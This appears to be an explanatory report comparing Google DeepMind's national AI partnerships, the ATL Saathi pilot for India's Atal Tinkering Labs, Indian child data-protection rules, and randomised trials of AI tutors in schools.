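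On 10 December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the government of the UK, where it was founded and has its headquarters. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hoped it would "offer a blueprint for other countries". British scientists were to get "priority access" to AlphaGenome, AI Co-scientist, WeatherNext and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini to design algorithms. The company also promised to open its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, where robots would make and examine hundreds of new materials a day. Fortune (2025) reported that these would include superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance.

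The British deal also covers safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023. Under a separate research memorandum, the institute and Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas and publish together. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three topics: monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, harm to users' wellbeing from models that follow instructions correctly, and AI's effects on the economy. The institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, includes only the first and third among the initial topics.

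The American agreement followed on 18 December. It belongs to the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI to double the pace of American science within a decade. Google was one of 24 organisations that had signed memorandums with the Department of Energy, alongside rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Google DeepMind offered AI Co-scientist to scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories from that day, according to Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*. AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext were to follow in early 2026.

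Google first put a value on its American support in July, when it committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text companies use to measure use of their models (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). Researchers who win Genesis Mission awards will get the scientific tools, and tens of thousands of laboratory staff will get a government version of Gemini for one year.

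Google DeepMind partnered with India next, in February 2026, and introduced the name "National Partnerships for AI" there. On 27 April it signed a memorandum with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. The main project was an "AI Campus" where Korean scientists could work with Google's experts. *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, 2026) reports a presidential adviser's statement that it would be Google's first such campus anywhere. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) describes it as a facility inside the company's existing Seoul offices. South Korea also asked for at least ten engineers from Google's American headquarters, and Hassabis promised only to consider the request.

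Singapore's agreement, announced on 20 May, is less focused on science. It builds on a 2022 memorandum and covers health, schools, job training and business as well as research. Google DeepMind will work with the National Research Foundation, Singapore's nearest equivalent to ANRF, to train researchers to use Co-Scientist. A*STAR, a separate public research agency, plans to give its staff Google's hypothesis generation tools through Google Cloud, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026).

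Google DeepMind and Google Cloud announced their European offer on 14 October at an AI summit in Dublin. Up to 200 researchers will get direct access to five scientific tools and $3 million in compute credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the credits as a shared pool, which would come to $15,000 per researcher if all 200 places are filled. The European Commission will choose the researchers from those funded through RAISE, the EU's institute for AI in science, according to trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* (Jones, 2025) put RAISE's initial funding at €107 million.

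Google had already promised several of its scientific tools to scientists in the UK, India and South Korea. Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026) reports that experts had complained that only American researchers could use advanced models, but that complaint doesn't fit Google's scientific tools well.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's page for the programme, *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI*, covered the UK, the US, India, South Korea and Singapore. No other country seems to have joined by early December. The Korean and Singaporean announcements use the programme's name. The British and American deals are older than the name, and Google DeepMind added them to the programme later. The European offer is not on the page, and news reports about it do not mention the programme, so it is probably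 separate.

### The terms side by side

| Partner and date | Legal form | Scientific tools named | Money or compute | Number of users | Joint safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, December 2025 | Memorandum, not legally binding, 36 months | AI Co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome, WeatherNext | None | Not stated | Yes, with the AI Security Institute |
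| US: Department of Energy, December 2025, expanded July 2026 | Memorandum | The UK's four, plus AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEarth Foundations | $40 million in tokens and credits | Tens of thousands for Gemini, not stated for the scientific tools | None stated |
| India: ANRF for science, Atal Tinkering Labs for schools, February 2026 | Not stated | AI Co-scientist, AlphaGenome, Earth AI | None stated for ANRF or the labs | Not stated | None stated |
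| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT, April 2026 | Memorandum | The UK's four, plus AlphaFold | None stated | Not stated | Yes, with the Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore: Ministry of Digital Development and Information, May 2026 | Memorandum | Co-Scientist, AlphaFold | $7 million to a health coalition, none stated for researchers' access | Not stated | Yes, on safety benchmarks |
| Europe: European Commission selects the researchers, October 2026 | Not stated | AlphaEarth Foundations, AlphaEvolve, AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, WeatherNext | $3 million in credits | Up to 200 | None reported |

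The $7 million in Singapore's row is a Google.org contribution to the Philanthropy Asia Alliance's health coalition, not a payment to the Singaporean government. Part of it will support work on infectious disease across Southeast Asia, according to Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026).

India's list does not yet include AlphaEvolve, which Google offered to the UK, the US, South Korea and Europe. It would suit the AI-SE mission, which invites proposals in mathematics and chip design. Henry Kvinge, a mathematician at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses AlphaEvolve to search large mathematical structures for connections, but told Kohli and Narain that the team was "still experimenting".

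### Whether India's terms are less specific

India's stated terms are the vaguest of the six, but most of the others have gaps too. Google gave neither the number of scientific users nor the monetary value of access for the UK, South Korea or Singapore. It has valued its support only for the US and Europe, and did so five and eight months after the Indian announcement. In February 2026, Google normally promised access under the programme without stating its value.

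The American figure of $40 million is also inexact. It is Google's valuation of its own services, presumably at the prices it charges customers, and providing them may cost Google much less. The figure covers both scientific tools and general office use of Gemini, and Kohli and Narain do not say how much is for each.

Europe's offer is precise but small, at $3 million, which is roughly the usual maximum for one AI-SE project in India. European researchers do have a stated route to the tools, which ANRF lacks. Scientists with RAISE funding can expect the Commission to consider them for one of 200 places. ANRF could run a similar selection among its grantees, since it already holds competitions for AI projects.

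South Korea's terms are also more specific than India's about who will take part. Google DeepMind named Seoul National University, the science university KAIST and three government-backed biology hubs as the first institutions it would explore projects with. For India, it named ANRF but no university or laboratory that would receive the scientific tools.

The number of likely users does not explain the difference. Google counted almost 190,000 AlphaFold users in the UK, only slightly more than in India, and over 85,000 in South Korea.

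The lack of joint safety research in India is a clearer gap. On the day of the Korean agreement, Hassabis called for South Korea, the UK and Singapore to cooperate urgently on safety measures, The Korea Times (2026) reported. Those are the three countries whose agreements include joint safety research. In Singapore, Google DeepMind is working with a government agency and the nonprofit MLCommons on safety tests that cover several languages and combine text with other media. Similar tests would be useful in India, which has many languages and where the company has promised an assistant for children. One possible reason for the omission is that ANRF is a research funder, while the UK and South Korea each have an institute dedicated to AI safety.

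The comparison is more favourable to India on schools. In the UK, Google DeepMind will only "seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, whereas for India, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the company would build the student assistant. But the British version has to meet the government's expectations for safety in education, and a tester can measure it against those.

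### What a memorandum of understanding binds the parties to

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do together. Some are effectively binding contracts, depending on their wording. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the full text of the UK agreement, which the parties describe as "voluntary, not legally binding".

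The UK could not sue Google for breaking the memorandum, for example by withdrawing AlphaGenome from British scientists. The UK has also made no financial commitment and has no obligation to buy Gemini or anything else. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028.

Some promises in the UK agreement are worded more firmly than others. British researchers "will receive" priority access, while Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments, and the company and Google Cloud "will explore" a version of Gemini for civil servants. None of these promises is enforceable, but a minister would have more trouble explaining it if the first failed than if the others did. According to the UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the department and the company still had to work out who would get priority.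 The same release wrongly describes AlphaGenome as using AI to "sequence strands of DNA".

The parties state that they will not share personal data with each other without a separate agreement. Data protection law applies to them with or without a memorandum. They also state that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in any competition for government contracts, and that they do not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a future purchase.

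Hassabis signed the memorandum, but the British government's legal partner is Google LLC in California, which the memorandum calls "Google DeepMind".

The UK appears to be the only one of the six partners whose agreement has a published text. The American memorandums may be just as loose, because the Department of Energy described the 24 signatories as organisations "interested in collaborating". Some signatories had only responded to a request for information, while others already had projects with the department.

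### The case for the agreements

Governments argue that the agreements can get advanced tools to their scientists sooner, without a long procurement process. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said the British partnership would use AI for the public good, with benefits including cheaper energy and more efficient public services. South Korea's science ministry expects help with K-Moonshot, its programme to raise research productivity and tackle large national problems. In Singapore, the senior official Chng Kai Fong said the agreement would let the government deploy AI "at scale" across several agencies.

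Google DeepMind argues that AI helps citizens most when its developers work with the institutions that serve them. It offers to support only those national ambitions that are "aligned to our company mission and principles".

The company also has a commercial interest in these agreements. Staff at American laboratories will get Gemini free for a year, after which the laboratories will presumably have to pay, negotiate an extension or stop using it. The free period is also a way to win customers. A*STAR's researchers will work on Google Cloud, and British departments may adopt Gemini. A government can accept all this knowingly and still benefit overall.

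Some early evidence points to practical benefits. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the US, Steven Spurgeon's team put Gemini in control of instruments and cut the time to calibrate a microscope from over 90 minutes to about 13. In the UK, Hassabis and colleagues say that Extract, a Gemini-based tool, can turn an old planning document into digital data in 40 seconds, compared with up to two hours by hand. Both results come from Google or its partners and measure only the time taken for one task, not whether a laboratory finds more materials or a council approves more homes.

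Google DeepMind's largest claim is that AI could add S$3.3 billion (US$2.5 billion) to Singapore's economy by 2040 through faster research. This forecast is for AI in general, so it is weak evidence of what the agreement itself would add.

### Criticism in the UK

The sharpest published criticism comes from the UK, and much of it predates the DeepMind memorandum. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced an agreement with Google Cloud that drew an outcry over its lack of transparency, The Stack reported. The government signed a memorandum with OpenAI the same month. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called that memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

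One objection is that such deals avoid the scrutiny of an ordinary purchase. When a department buys software, it normally has to state what it needs and let other companies compete. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said voluntary partnerships "don't follow the usual procurement rules", Claw Times reported in a summary of a Guardian article.

The government has in effect replied that it has bought nothing. The clause on competitions for contracts also promises equal treatment if the government buys something later. This answers part of the objection, since rivals can still enter a later tender. But by then Google may know the department's problems well and civil servants may already be used to Gemini, and a clause about the tender itself cannot remove that advantage.

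A UK member of parliament asked in March 2026 how many of the government's AI memorandums were with companies headquartered in the country. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no number but listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic and said all had a headquarters or a significant office in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). On fair access for British firms, he pointed to a new strategy for buying AI that is meant to support small companies and start-ups.

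Other critics worry about corporate influence. The Citizens' *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025) argues that American companies are becoming part of critical government systems without scrutiny, and asks what they expect in return. The published memorandum addresses this only in part, since it rules out an obligation to buy but sets up no outside check on what the company and officials discuss. The AI Security Institute is also in an awkward position, because Google DeepMind voluntarily gives it access to the models whose risks it studies. Without that access, though, it would know much less about them.

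It is also unclear how to judge whether the British deal has worked. Another parliamentary question was whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan referred to the published memorandums and gave examples of work with Anthropic and OpenAI, but mentioned only general collaboration on safety with Google DeepMind. Claw Times says the Guardian reported around the same time that the DeepMind agreement was still in the "early stages of planning".

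Such deals can move slowly. More than seven months after OpenAI signed its memorandum with the UK, the technology department said in reply to a freedom of information request that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the agreement, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The department said it was pleased with progress and pointed to work on testing and safeguards. Narayan had also mentioned a project between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice, which the department's answer about its own trials would not cover.

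The US has reduced one of these risks by signing with 24 organisations at once and requiring anything made for the Genesis Mission to be "architecture-agnostic", which should make it easier to switch suppliers. ANRF's public terms with Google include no such condition. However, ANRF requires AI-SE teams to release open models or data, which would offer similar protection for work done under the AI-SE mission.

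## Atal Tinkering Labs from the February promise to the July pilot

The Atal Tinkering Labs were almost ten years old when Google promised to bring Gemini into them. The government launched the Atal Innovation Mission in 2016 and funded the first labs in the 2016–17 financial year. The labs are for grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18, and have sensors, hand tools, 3D printers, and electronics and robotics kits, according to *From Classrooms to Creation Labs* (2025), a government backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau.

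A school receives up to 20 lakh (2 million) rupees, or roughly $20,000. Half pays for setting up the lab, and the other half covers running costs for up to five years. The mission had funded 4,978 labs by March 2020 and had approved the first payment for about three quarters of them in 2019, according to Athena Infonomics' *Assessment of Atal Tinkering Labs*, which the mission commissioned in 2023. The five years are over for those labs, so unless late instalments are still due, the schools have to find other money for parts and repairs.

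### Who teaches in the labs

Athena Infonomics, a consultancy, studied 493 working labs. In 77 per cent of them, the teacher in charge also taught ordinary classes and spent only 28 per cent of the school day on the lab. Another 21 per cent had someone who managed only the lab. Just over half of the schools had only one teacher involved in the lab, so it could be inaccessible when that teacher was away.

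Most of the teachers in charge had studied science, but only 5 per cent had a background in electronics and 4 per cent in engineering. About 61 per cent had received some training for the lab. The mission's guidelines provide for an honorarium of 5,000 rupees, yet only 26 per cent of schools paid the teacher in charge anything extra.

The mission also recruits professionals as unpaid mentors. Its records showed a mentor at 432 of the 493 schools, but only 176 of those schools could confirm having one. Some mentors told Athena Infonomics that schools had missed the email introducing them. Others had lost interest or found that the school didn't want an outsider. A science teacher with little time, some training and no mentor could well use help planning a robotics project, so Google chose a real problem. The mentor figures also show that the mission's records can overstate progress.

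### How many labs are in regular use

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the labs in regular use. When a member of parliament asked in November 2024 how many labs were active, the Ministry of Planning replied that the mission had established 10,000 and referred to the Athena Infonomics study for their effects (*Active Atal Tinkering Labs under Atal Innovation Mission*, 2024).

That study is the best evidence available, although it gives no single figure for regular use either. Of the 500 schools in the sample, 15 had no lab when researchers visited. Of the 493 labs studied, including a few replacements, 55 per cent had a fixed place in the school timetable. The share was 71 per cent in private schools and 45 per cent in government schools. On average, labs held about two sessions of 45 to 50 minutes a week for each age group.

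Labs without a timetable may still be busy, since many of these schools opened them during breaks, after school or at weekends. But the study's overall picture is probably too favourable. The researchers drew their sample from districts with many labs and replaced any school that had returned its grant. Most of the answers came from principals and lab teachers, who had an interest in a good report. The study also covers only labs funded by March 2020, about half of today's network.

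A smaller assessment found problems inside labs that were open. The technology company Capgemini paid for teacher training in 120 labs until December 2024. In Capgemini's *Teacher Training for Atal Tinkering Labs-Niti Aayog* (2026), 96 per cent of the students surveyed agreed that their lab was functional and accessible when they needed it, and 78 per cent said that equipment such as robotics kits and 3D printers worked properly. Students also reported broken laptops, missing tools, uncharged batteries and dead motors, and they spent only two to three hours a week in the lab. Teachers mentioned slow repairs and internet problems. Capgemini gives no sample size, but the percentages would fit about 27 students and 15 teachers, far too few to describe 10,000 labs. These labs had also received extra support, so others may be in worse condition.

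The labs have also been short of money for upkeep. In 2024–25 the mission aimed to pay follow-on grants to 2,000 labs but reached only a little over 1,000, according to a 2026 report by the Indian Parliament's finance committee. The mission expected about the same result in 2025–26. The government blamed late cabinet approval for the mission and a change of payment system that blocked grants for several months.

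### What the 10,000 schools and 11 million students are

The Press Information Bureau published both figures in December 2025, two months before Google used them, so neither is a forecast of how many people will use Google's assistants.

The figure of 11 million students is doubtful even as a measure of who uses the labs. That is 1,100 students per lab. In groups of 40, a lab would need about 28 sessions a week for each student to visit once, but Athena Infonomics found about two for each of three age groups. The Press Information Bureau describes the students as "actively engaged", but the number looks more like the total enrolment of schools that have a lab, or a running total since 2016.

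The government has also announced 50,000 more labs in government schools. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau wrote as if the programme had started, but the planning ministry said in the finance committee's later report that a draft note for the cabinet was still being prepared. The education ministry will run these labs, not the Atal Innovation Mission, which is Google's partner. Google would presumably need a new arrangement to reach them.

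### ATL Saathi as launched in July

Google DeepMind began piloting ATL Saathi (*saathi* is Hindi for "companion") on 14 July 2026. Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026) describes it as a "desktop web application" for teachers, meaning they use it in a browser on a computer. The company planned to bring it to 100 schools in 2026 and eventually to 10,000.

One part of the application trains teachers. The labs already had a curriculum and training videos, some of them long. Google has put the training material into NotebookLM, its tool for working with a chosen set of documents. Teachers can use it to get a summary, an AI-generated infographic, a short video overview and a quiz for 12 core modules.

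The other part plans projects and covers 10 modules. Ajjarapu and Dhar describe two ways to use it. In "push" mode, the teacher asks for project ideas suited to a particular grade and the curriculum. In "pull" mode, a student brings a problem, and the assistant gives the teacher assembly instructions, a wiring diagram and safety precautions. Gemini 3.5 Flash generates these answers. Teachers can use eight languages, which Ajjarapu and Dhar do not name. India's constitution lists 22 languages, so some teachers will have to work in a second language for now.

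The name is easy to confuse with ATL Sarthi ("charioteer"), an older government scheme unrelated to Gemini. The scheme groups nearby labs into clusters so that strong schools can help weaker ones, and gives schools a dashboard to report their own performance. The first cluster had 18 schools in Mysuru district, according to the Atal Innovation Mission's *ATL Sarthi*. IANS's *NITI Aayog launches ATL Sarthi, Mentor India Academy to deepen school‑level innovation* reports that the mission extended the scheme to 379 labs in Telangana in April 2026. That figure does not measure the reach of Google's application.

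Even the official figures for Sarthi seem inconsistent. The finance committee's report lists over 2,753 clusters, usually of 20 to 30 labs each. That would require at least 55,000 labs, more than five times as many as exist. The 2,753 figure may instead be the number of labs in clusters.

### From a student's problem to a circuit

Ajjarapu and Dhar do not publish a full example of a "pull" request, so the one below is invented. It shows what a good answer would need to contain.

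Suppose a grade 8 student notices that the water tank on the school roof often overflows because nobody on the ground can see when it is full. The teacher enters the problem and lists the parts in the lab: an Arduino Uno (a small programmable circuit board), an ultrasonic distance sensor, a buzzer, a light-emitting diode (LED) and some resistors. A sensible design would mount the sensor under the lid, facing down, and sound an alarm when the water comes within 20 centimetres of the sensor.

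The assembly steps could be:

1. Unplug the board and connect the parts as in the wiring plan.
2. Load a program that makes the sensor send out a pulse of sound and measures the time until the echo returns.
3. Convert the time to a distance. Sound travels about 0.034 centimetres per microsecond and has to go down and back, so the distance is the time × 0.034 / 2. An echo after 1,176 microseconds means that the water is 20 centimetres away.
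4. Make the program switch on the buzzer and the LED at 20 centimetres or less.
5. Test the alarm over a bucket of water before taking it to the roof.

The wiring diagram would show these connections as a drawing:

| Part | Connects to |
|---|---|
| Sensor, power | 5V on the Arduino |
| Sensor, ground | GND |
| Sensor, trigger | Pin 9 |
| Sensor, echo | Pin 10 |
| Buzzer | Pin 8 and GND |
| LED | Pin 7 through a 220-ohm resistor, and GND |

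The safety notes should tell the class to power the circuit from a USB port or a battery pack, keep the board dry and leave any work on the roof to an adult. They should also warn against connecting the circuit to the water pump, because the pump runs on mains electricity at about 230 volts, which can kill. A bright student will soon suggest having the alarm switch the pump off automatically. A good assistant would then help only with the alarm or tell the teacher to bring in an electrician.

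Small details can make such a plan wrong. If the lab has a Raspberry Pi instead of an Arduino, the same wiring could damage it, because this common type of sensor returns a 5-volt signal and the Pi's pins are built for 3.3 volts. An engineer would probably notice the problem, but a biology teacher in charge of the lab might not, and such teachers need the tool most. Ajjarapu and Dhar do not report how often the instructions and diagrams are correct.

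The assistant also needs an accurate list of the lab's parts. Many labs may not have one, since only 4 per cent of the teachers in charge knew of the mission's inventory guidelines when Athena Infonomics asked. A teacher who asks for a project without checking which parts are available could get a good plan that the class can't build.

### The promise and the product

Hassabis and colleagues made several promises to the labs in February. The July launch matches one of them well.

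| February promise | What the July launch included |
|---|---|
| Integrate Gemini into teachers' work | ATL Saathi, as a pilot |
| Help to bring robotics and coding into local curricula | Material based on the labs' existing curriculum |
| Let teachers point a camera at a broken circuit for advice | Not among the listed features |
| Build a guardrailed assistant for students | Mentioned again, with no date |

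The largest gap is between the last promise, an assistant for students, and the product, ATL Saathi, which is for teachers. Students can't use it themselves, and benefit only if it helps their teacher. Ajjarapu and Dhar recall the promise and announce the teachers' application in the next sentence, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

The pilot is also small, covering 100 schools, or about 1 per cent of the network. If these schools average as many lab teachers as those Athena Infonomics studied, about 170 people could use the application in its first year.

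Google gave no date for the student assistant, so it has not broken its promise. There are good reasons to begin with teachers, who can catch some mistakes before they reach children. A student chatbot would also do little for a lab whose teacher is unsure what to do. The camera may come later too, although a phone would be easier to point at a circuit than a desktop computer.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor the mission appears to have released the student assistant, published results from the pilot, or confirmed that all 100 schools have started. The lack of results isn't surprising after less than five months, but it leaves Google aiming for 10,000 schools with no published evidence that the application works in the first 100.

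It isn't clear how Google will judge the pilot. Ajjarapu and Dhar hope teachers will report a lighter administrative load, more efficiency and more confidence in helping students. The features they list for ATL Saathi could save time on preparing lessons, but none appears to help with lab teachers' paperwork, which includes keeping records, reporting on activities and uploading certificates of how the school spent its grant. All three outcomes would also be self-reported. A stronger test would check whether students finish more projects or learn more, as some classroom trials of AI have tried to do.

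The choice of schools will affect the pilot's results. Private schools are much more likely to have the lab on the timetable, so a pilot made up mostly of well-run private schools could look successful and still give the mission little evidence of what would work in a rural government school. Ajjarapu and Dhar do not explain how Google and the mission chose the 100 schools.

Teachers may also not open the application. The mission already had a dashboard for its labs, and Athena Infonomics found in a review of 1,000 labs that 27 per cent had never logged in. Among the visited schools that didn't use it, the most common reason was that they saw no need. ATL Saathi may do better because it offers teachers more than a reporting form does. The number of schools that use it will be a much better measure of success than the number with access, which will always be larger.

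### Data protection for students under 18

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child, which includes nearly all students in the labs. This limit is higher than in the European Union, where each member state chooses an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services themselves. The act's main duties take effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government issued in November 2025. They don't yet bind the pilot, but they would apply to a student assistant released in time for the following school year.

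The duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use a child's personal data. It must first get a parent's consent and be able to verify that the person who agrees is an identifiable adult. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour, aim advertising at them, or use their data in any way likely to harm their well-being. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is 200 crore (2 billion) rupees.

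A teachers' tool largely avoids all this because its users are adults who can consent, and a question about wiring a water sensor need not mention any child. With a student assistant, every user is a child, and every conversation linked to an account is that child's personal data. Students may also tell a chatbot things unrelated to robotics, such as trouble at home.

Getting parental consent across the labs would be a large task. If the assistant were offered to all 11 million students and the parents of one in ten did not complete the form, 1.1 million children would be left out. The government's rules let a company check a parent's age against reliable details it already holds, or through an official digital token. Both are easier for a family in Bengaluru whose parents have their own Google accounts than for a family in a village that shares one phone.

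The ban on tracking creates a design problem. A good tutor remembers that a student struggled with resistors last week, but software that does the same is arguably monitoring the child's behaviour. The rules exempt schools that track students for educational activities or for their safety, but it is less clear whether this would protect Google. If Google handled the data only on a school's instructions, the school would be mainly responsible and could try to rely on the exemption. If Google also used the conversations to improve Gemini, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would probably need each parent's consent. Another exemption, for public services that benefit children, might apply if the mission ran the assistant itself. Neither exemption lifts the ban on uses likely to harm a child's well-being.

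Google could reduce the burden by collecting less data. If students used the assistant on a shared lab computer without individual accounts, and it deleted each conversation afterwards, it would hold far less information about any one child. It would also be a weaker tutor, because it couldn't draw on earlier conversations.

Even ATL Saathi can receive children's data. A teacher might paste in a class list to sort students into project groups, or describe one student's difficulties to get a suitable project. Ajjarapu and Dhar do not mention any instruction to the pilot schools to leave such details out.

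## Evidence on AI assistants in schools

In February, Google supported its plans for Indian schools with a single study, a randomised trial at City Montessori School, a network of private schools in Lucknow. Hassabis and colleagues gave one early finding, that in "almost three out of every four conversations" with Gemini, students tried to develop their understanding rather than just look for a quick answer. Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) had reported the same finding on 28 January. The finding describes how students behaved, and results on what they learned do not seem to have been published.

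### The Lucknow trial

The trial is well designed. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) sets out the plan, which was registered in October 2025, just before the lessons with Gemini began. It covered about 4,150 students in grades 8 and 9, in 100 classrooms at seven schools. A computer randomly assigned half the classrooms to Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that offers hints and questions instead of direct answers. These classes were to use it in about half of their maths lessons for eight or nine weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons.

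The same teachers taught both groups, so better teachers can't explain a difference between the groups. But a teacher might carry ideas from the Gemini lessons into the ordinary ones, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The main outcome is the score on a standardised maths test at the end.

The "three out of four" figure comes from students' conversations with Gemini. Only the Gemini classrooms had these conversations, so there is no comparison figure and random assignment does not strengthen the result. Guided Learning also steers students away from quick answers, so the figure partly reflects the software's design. Asking thoughtful questions about algebra for eight weeks also does not guarantee that a student learns more than a classmate who spent the time on worksheets.

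The Gemini lessons were due to run until 20 February, two days after the announcement in New Delhi, so Google could not have had the final test results by then. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published them. The school's manager, Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, presented the study at a Google forum linked to the summit, but City Montessori School's *Prof. Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, Manager, CMS, at the AI for Learning Forum* gives no test scores.

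Fab AI, which runs the trial with Google DeepMind, has probably analysed at least some of the data, because its plan for a second trial uses a statistic from an earlier one at the same schools. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science* (Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman), which sets out that plan, describes a test of Guided Learning in physics and chemistry with about 9,000 students in 240 classrooms. The trial's registry entry (2026) listed it as ongoing in August.

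### Three trials with results

Researchers usually report the effects of such trials in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread around the average. If a test's standard deviation is 10 marks, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations is 2.6 marks.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. The estimated gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

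Google and Fab AI also equate the gain from eight weeks of lessons with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion implies that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. Where students progress much faster, the same gain of 0.26 standard deviations would equal much less than a year of learning.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two school years, randomly chosen grades used it in daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI.

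Students mostly ignored the tutor. Nearly all tried it once, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The third trial found that an AI tutor lowered students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual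 threshold, according to *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper.

### Why the results differ

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8, whole classes | Grades 6 to 8, behind in maths | Undergraduates |
| Who directed the AI's use | Teachers, as part of a lesson | Students, during supervised practice | Students, with materials the instructor chose |
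| Time with the AI | About 15 hours in nine weeks | Little | Varied by student |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Outcome | Maths test | Maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

Differences in use probably explain much of the gap between the first two. Teachers in Sierra Leone were asked for 12 hours and gave more, whereas most students in Tennessee didn't open the tutor, though it was one click away. Tennessee is the more typical case. LA School Report describes another AI tutor that students used for about two minutes a week in one American district and five in another, when the programme called for two half-hour sessions.

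Teachers also did much more in Sierra Leone. They set each lesson's goal, wrote the opening prompts, paired students at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. The Maryland instructors chose the tutor's materials and could set how directly it answered, but their students used it alone and took part much less in the course's online activities (a fall of 0.90 standard deviations). About 74 per cent of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on their own work.

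A fourth trial suggests that AI can help at universities when instructors plan the work around it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

Part of the loss in Maryland could come from missing work. Final grades often include coursework, so a student who skips online quizzes can lose marks without knowing less than other students. A supervised exam is a better measure of what a student can do without help.

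Starting level is the factor that casts the most doubt on the hope that AI will help weaker students catch up. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's earlier score. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one equally far below would gain only 0.06. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference by starting level, but their trial could have detected only a large one.

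All these factors changed at once from one trial to the next, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Tools for teachers

ATL Saathi advises teachers, so trials of teachers' tools are a closer comparison than trials of tutors. The clearest result on time comes from a trial of 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools in England, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT*. Teachers who planned lessons with ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, compared with 81.5 minutes for the comparison group, a saving of 31 per cent. The foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that an expert panel saw no difference in quality when it didn't know which materials came from ChatGPT users.

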